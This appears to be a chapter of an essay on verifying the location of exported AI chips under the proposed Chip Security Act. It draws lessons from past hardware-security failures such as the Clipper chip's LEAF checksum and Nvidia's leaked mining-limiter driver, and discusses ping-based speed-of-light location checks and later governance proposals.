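In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip for encrypting telephone calls and data that would keep out everyone except investigators with legal permission to listen. The Clipper chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes its 128 bits:

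- 32 bits for the serial number of the sending chip
- 80 bits for the key to the conversation, encrypted with a key unique to that chip
- 16 bits for a checksum

The sending chip encrypted all of this with a global key that every Clipper chip shared. Investigators who intercepted the LEAF could use the global key to read the serial number. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's own key, and with both halves the investigators could recover the key to the conversation.

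The receiving chip was supposed to check that the sender had supplied a genuine LEAF. It did not have the sending chip's own key, so it could not check the encrypted conversation key, only whether the checksum matched the conversation. It would therefore accept any 128-bit number with a matching checksum, even if the rest was meaningless.

Blaze, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, could not calculate such a number without the global key. But the NSA, which had designed the system, had lent the laboratory some prototype cards. Each card indicated whether it accepted a given LEAF, so he could find such a number by trial.

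1. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, so a random number passes about once in 65,536 attempts.
2. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds.
3. 65,536 × 0.038 seconds is 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.
4. With 60 cards working at once, the search would take about 42 seconds.

Forty-two minutes is too long to wait for a telephone call to start, but the delay hardly matters for e-mail or stored files. The recipient needed no special equipment. Only an investigator who tried to use the LEAF would have found it worthless.

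A longer checksum would have fixed this. With 32 bits, the same card would have needed about five years per message, and with 64 bits about 22 billion years. But the LEAF had no spare room, and lengthening it would have meant changing the chips and the software that used them. As an easier fix, Blaze suggested leaving out 16 bits of the encrypted key and using the space for the checksum. Investigators could then have found the missing bits by trial and error in a few seconds.

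Blaze called this a weakness of the architecture, because the chips did what their designers intended. In the classification used for the consoles, it is a class (b) cryptographic mistake, because the cipher was sound but the designers gave the check that depended on it far too few bits.

Even with a longer checksum, two parties who both wanted to avoid surveillance could have had the receiver's chip generate a LEAF and accept it as if it had come from the sender, who then never had to transmit one. The investigators took no part in the conversation and could do little once the chips were on sale. A government that checks exported AI chips is in a better position, because it can query the chip directly.

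NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the techniques affected only the law-enforcement feature and left users' privacy intact. That was true, but the government had created the chip to provide that feature. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, doubts that the flaw decided Clipper's fate. Software could already encrypt almost for free, so few companies wanted to buy special hardware, and a database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with the chip.

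### The mining limiter: a driver without the limit

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 to run at about half speed when mining Ethereum. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limit as a combination of changes to the hardware, the card's BIOS and the driver (the program through which a computer uses the card). According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between these three parts prevented owners from removing the limit.

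In March, Nvidia published a test driver for developers that lacked part of the code for slowing the card down, so owners who installed it could mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware found that many websites already offered copies.

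The driver did come from Nvidia, and the handshake presumably confirmed this, so nobody had to attack it. The cryptography was not at fault, which puts this failure in class (d). It still resembles the test keys that PC makers left in their firmware, because in both cases something meant for the company's own engineers reached customers. Running a mining program on every new driver before release would have exposed the error in minutes.

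### The Chip Security Act

The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell its best AI chips to China. Smugglers take some there anyway, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025 to expose such smuggling. The bill's deadline and requirements have changed since.

The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the deadline to one year and added a list of acceptable methods. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June, kept the one-year deadline.

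| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | one year | one year |
| What exporters must be able to verify | the chip's location | the chip's location | whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| List of methods | no | yes | yes |
| Does it tell the department to require new hardware? | leaves this open | no | no |
| Does it tell the department to require kill switches? | no, but it orders a study of ways to alter smuggled chips | no | no |

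The June amendment names four kinds of mechanism:

- regular inspections or inventories at the site that the US government approved
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- "ping-based" location checks, in which a chip answers a trusted server at a known place
- any other method, or combination of methods, that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

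The second kind, which the bill calls "attestations", are statements by people, unlike the signed reports that chips produce in remote attestation. Only the ping-based checks necessarily depend on cryptography in the chip. The department could meet its deadline with inspections and paperwork alone, and the console record would then be little help in predicting the result.

The department has 210 days to report which mechanisms it plans to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules and 365 days to issue the final rule and impose the requirement. If it chose pings, chip makers would learn its preference about five months before they had to comply and see draft rules about three months before. Because a new chip takes years to design, the first mechanisms would have to run as software or firmware on chips whose circuits and boot ROMs are already final.

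In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the deadlines are far too long given the speed of AI progress. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, suspects that industry pressure extended the deadlines and wants the department to act well before them.

In July, lawmakers moved to put the Act and two other export-control measures into the defence bill, which Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and that Congress might release the bill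 within days. Congress does not appear to have released it by 5 December, so the deadline could still change. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the choice of mechanisms remains.

### What "feasible" means

When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that the necessary technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, disagreed in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions.

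In an August 2025 blog post, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued against back doors and kill switches in chips and cited the Clipper chip as a warning.

Foster and the industry association may be talking about different things. Nvidia is surely right that it can make a chip answer a ping, which is easy. It is much harder to ensure that the answer stays true when the chip's owner wants to falsify it, and few people have tested that on AI chips. The mining limiter was feasible in the first sense, since Nvidia built it and it slowed the cards down. The company was also confident that owners could not remove it.

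### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that could meet part of the proposed law. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips, and the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. In a press release of 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The results would be available for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep checking in person that delivered chips are where they should be.

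The announcement came three days before Huang's Senate hearing, while Congress was settling the defence bill, so Nvidia had reason to look cooperative. Nvidia did not explain in the announcement how the tool would withstand a customer trying to deceive it. The tool is useful for honest customers, who may lose track of thousands of chips, and for catching careless resellers. Its value against professional smugglers depends on how well it protects the keys and software used to produce each answer.

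### Location from the speed of light

A ping-based check relies on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre. If a server gets an answer one millisecond after asking a question, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so whatever answered is within 100 kilometres. Slow equipment or a winding cable can make the chip seem farther away, but never closer.

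Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets an answer from one of them after three milliseconds. That chip is within 300 kilometres of the server, an area that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Mainland China and the island of Hainan are more than 1,800 kilometres away, so even an answer after ten milliseconds would rule them out. An answer after 40 milliseconds would not be much help, because the chip could be 4,000 kilometres away or nearby on a slow network.

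(Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through ordinary fibre. A cautious inspector would therefore allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond instead of 100, which in this example still rules out China after ten milliseconds.)

The timing shows only that some machine near the server answered. Proving that it was the chip takes cryptography:

1. The server picks a new random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
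2. The chip signs the number with a private key that exists only inside that chip.
3. The server stops the clock when the answer arrives.
4. It checks the signature with the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that serial number.

If the chip is in China, a computer in Singapore can forward the ping to it, but the answer will arrive too late. But a computer in Singapore that holds a copy of the chip's private key can answer correctly and on time. Locating a chip by ping therefore depends on keeping the key secret inside the chip, and many of the makers in this history failed to keep such secrets.

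The signing itself also takes time, and every millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The formally verified Parfait device, which makes 1.1 signatures a second, would be useless here because its delay would allow a distance of about 90,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's circumference. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who made the chip sign faster could then keep it farther away than the server calculated. Designers can avoid this by having the chip immediately return a short answer that depends on a secret, and sign the whole exchange later, when timing no longer matters.

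### Where the old mistakes would fit

The following table sets past mistakes beside the matching parts of a location check.

| Part of the check | Past mistake | Likely result here | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's random number | Samsung let callers choose an initialisation vector that had already served once | a computer near the server replays answers that it collected earlier | a new number each time, valid only for a moment |
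| The chip's signing nonce | Sony repeated it, and PuTTY's began with zeros | anyone with enough answers can calculate the chip's private key | hedged nonces, and a test that compares many signatures |
| The length of the proof | Clipper had a 16-bit checksum | guessing works | a full-length signature and a limit on wrong answers |
| The server's signature check | Nintendo compared hashes as text on the Wii and parsed signatures loosely on the 3DS | the server accepts forged answers | build the complete expected block and compare all of it |
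| The hash of the chip's firmware | Microsoft used TEA and AMD used CMAC | altered firmware passes as genuine | a standard hash function |
| The chip's identity key | Nintendo left keys in memory, and AMD's firmware could write to the fuses holding a root secret | another machine answers in the chip's name | a separate key for each chip that never leaves it, and a list of withdrawn keys |
| The maker's signing key | MSI lost control of its keys, and PC makers used test keys | anyone can sign firmware that gives false answers | a hardware security module, and a second key in reserve |
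| The boot ROM | Nvidia and Apple left errors in their USB recovery modes | an attacker's code runs before any check, and no update can fix this | very little code, with a proof of memory safety |
| The update path | Xbox 360 owners went back to faulty versions, and Nvidia released a driver without the mining limit | genuine but faulty firmware stays usable | a version counter in fuses, and a test of the restriction before every release |

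The server's two tasks should be the easiest to get right, because a chip's owner cannot open the server or disturb its voltage, and its operator can correct an error within hours. Nintendo's comparison error would have been a minor incident on a server. Clipper's short checksum did so much damage partly because senders could test unlimited guesses on their own cards. A server could stop after a few wrong answers and require an explanation from the owner.

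The chip's own tasks are harder, and the deadline leaves no time to add new circuits, so the first system has to rely on the keys and boot ROMs in existing chips. Designers could build on Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, which already sign attestation reports for confidential computing. But memory interposers have already exposed attestation keys on Intel's and AMD's processors, and the boot ROM of Nvidia's own Tegra X1 had an unpatchable flaw. Neither weakness necessarily applies to Nvidia's AI chips, but both show that experienced chip makers leave gaps of this kind.

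The past cases support predicting that the first version will contain some serious mistake. They don't show which part would fail first, because there are so few unpatchable breaks and several of them are hard to classify.

### Does hurry cause mistakes?

The usual argument against a deadline is that engineers in a hurry make more errors, and the first Xbox fits it well. Microsoft announced the console in March 2000 and was selling it 20 months later. During the design, Microsoft switched from AMD's processor to Intel's and from RC5 to RC4, and each change disabled part of the start-up check. It then chose TEA for the revised chip while consoles with the exposed key were already on sale.

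Sony had far more time to develop the PlayStation 3 but still signed the console's software with a repeated nonce. It announced its work on the Cell processor with IBM and Toshiba in March 2001, more than five years before the console launched in November 2006.

Two consoles are too few to settle the question, and a product's schedule is weak evidence of how long its engineers spent on a particular piece of code. Somebody at Sony may have written the signing program in a single hurried week. How long each console went unbroken doesn't help either, since Sony's support for Linux probably delayed the attacks on the PlayStation 3.

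Other cases suggest that time alone does not prevent mistakes. Infineon's timing leak went undetected through 14 years of evaluations, and AMD could have reconsidered its use of CMAC with every generation from Zen 1 in 2017 to Zen 5 in 2024.

It is unclear whether Clipper was rushed. Blaze writes that the NSA "hurriedly" drew up the plans after learning that AT&T was about to sell a telephone encryption device without a back door. In answers to a Senate subcommittee, NIST (1994) said key escrow took about five years to develop. Both accounts can be true, because NIST was describing the concept and said that final development and approval of the standard began only in April 1993. NIST also had an interest in making the project look deliberate, and Blaze was writing from memory 18 years later.

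The mistakes most plausibly caused by hurry came from late changes, when someone replaced one part without checking what else depended on it, as with the Xbox's processor and cipher. The slow projects failed because nobody asked questions such as who knew AMD's key or whether two of Sony's signatures had anything in common. A deadline makes people less likely to ask such questions, but removing it does not ensure that they will.

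Past reviews give a firmer reason to worry about the schedule. Google's two reviews of Intel's TDX took nine and five months. The June amendment leaves about five months between the department's report and the compliance date. A review as long as Google's second would fit only if the makers had finished their design by the day of the report and needed no time to correct what the reviewers found.

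Using software and firmware makes haste less dangerous, because makers can repair both after the deadline. Errors in how a chip stores or uses its identity key are worse, since an update cannot make a copied key secret again. The department could also reduce the time pressure by starting with the mechanisms on the list that need no new code, such as inspections and company statements, and requiring pings only after outside experts had examined them. But smugglers would benefit from the delay, and Rehman's complaint has some merit if inspections are weak.

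### How AI chips differ from consoles

The console record may be too pessimistic in some respects for AI chips. A console works without contacting its maker, so an owner who refused updates could keep a working break for good, but an AI chip has to pass a location check repeatedly. If Nvidia or the government learns that someone has extracted a key, the server can stop accepting it. If each chip has its own key, this blocks only the compromised chips.

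Withdrawing a key does not stop a chip from computing, because the bill does not require a kill switch. A smuggled chip can also fail to respond. In both cases the system raises an alarm that a person has to investigate. The June amendment allows the department to demand a report if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. If maintenance or network faults kept 1% of the chips now covered by Fleet Intelligence from responding on a given day, someone would have to sort through 1,000 alarms. Officials who got used to ignoring false alarms would also ignore real ones.

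Inspections give the government a second source of evidence that does not depend on the chip's responses. Suppose a company should have 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 1,000 of them. An inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing, since the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 100 chips are gone, the chance of finding one missing falls to 26%, and the inspector would need to ask for about 300 chips to raise it to 95%.

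Inspections work only if the company cannot prepare for them. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced, so a company might move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. It might also borrow chips to replace missing ones. Inspectors can guard against false labels by having each chip sign a random number while they stand in front of it.

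There are also fewer places to watch. Sony sold tens of millions of PlayStation 3 consoles, mostly to private homes. AI chips are usually in data centres that hold thousands of them, use a great deal of electricity and belong to companies with something to lose if they are caught breaking the rules. But a smuggling company can pay specialists to do difficult work on every chip, so its method doesn't have to be simple enough for ordinary owners to copy, as a console hack did.

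The high price of AI chips favours the attacker. A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so an attack that costs $1,000 per chip would add only a few percent to the price. Microsoft's target, an attack cost of $600 per console, would therefore deter nobody here. A chipmaker would have to set its target far higher, well above the cost of the interposers that defeated server processors.

The adversary may also be a state, with electron microscopes, its own chip designers and years to work on a single chip model. Sony learned of its repeated nonce from a public talk, and Nvidia was notified of the Tegra flaw before it became public. A state that found a similar flaw in a location check would have no reason to publish it and would keep using it in secret. Twelve years without a public break are some evidence that the Xbox One was secure, because hackers wanted the credit for breaking it. The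 same record would be much weaker evidence that an export control was secure.

### Proposals for later hardware

Most researchers who want to build rules for AI into chips have in mind stronger controls that would take longer than a one-year deadline allows. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that AI chips already contain many of the necessary parts. It argues that makers would have to harden these parts considerably before a government could rely on them against capable attackers. This is consistent with the record of console makers, who usually had the right components but used them incorrectly.

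*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, examines two designs. In the first, a chip needs regular licences to keep working. In the second, chips can exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group, which stops a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large supercomputer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues go further in their 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A separate processor would check that the chip's work follows agreed rules, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. They want the design to be open so that countries that distrust each other can examine it.

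These controls could prevent misuse, whereas a location check can only report it. They would also make a mistake more damaging. Forging an answer to a ping hides one chip, but anyone who obtained the key for issuing licences could make unlimited numbers of smuggled chips work. If a licensing system wrongly blocks legitimate chips, an honest customer's data centre stops. The industry's fear of kill switches is therefore reasonable even if one trusts the government that holds the key.

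The June amendment allows for stronger mechanisms in a second stage. The department would assess improvements within two years of enactment and could require them up to two years after completing that assessment. Makers might then have up to four years, enough to change a boot ROM, test trial chips and let outsiders review the design. The assessment must also estimate the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale. Makers would need that estimate to decide how much protection each key requires.
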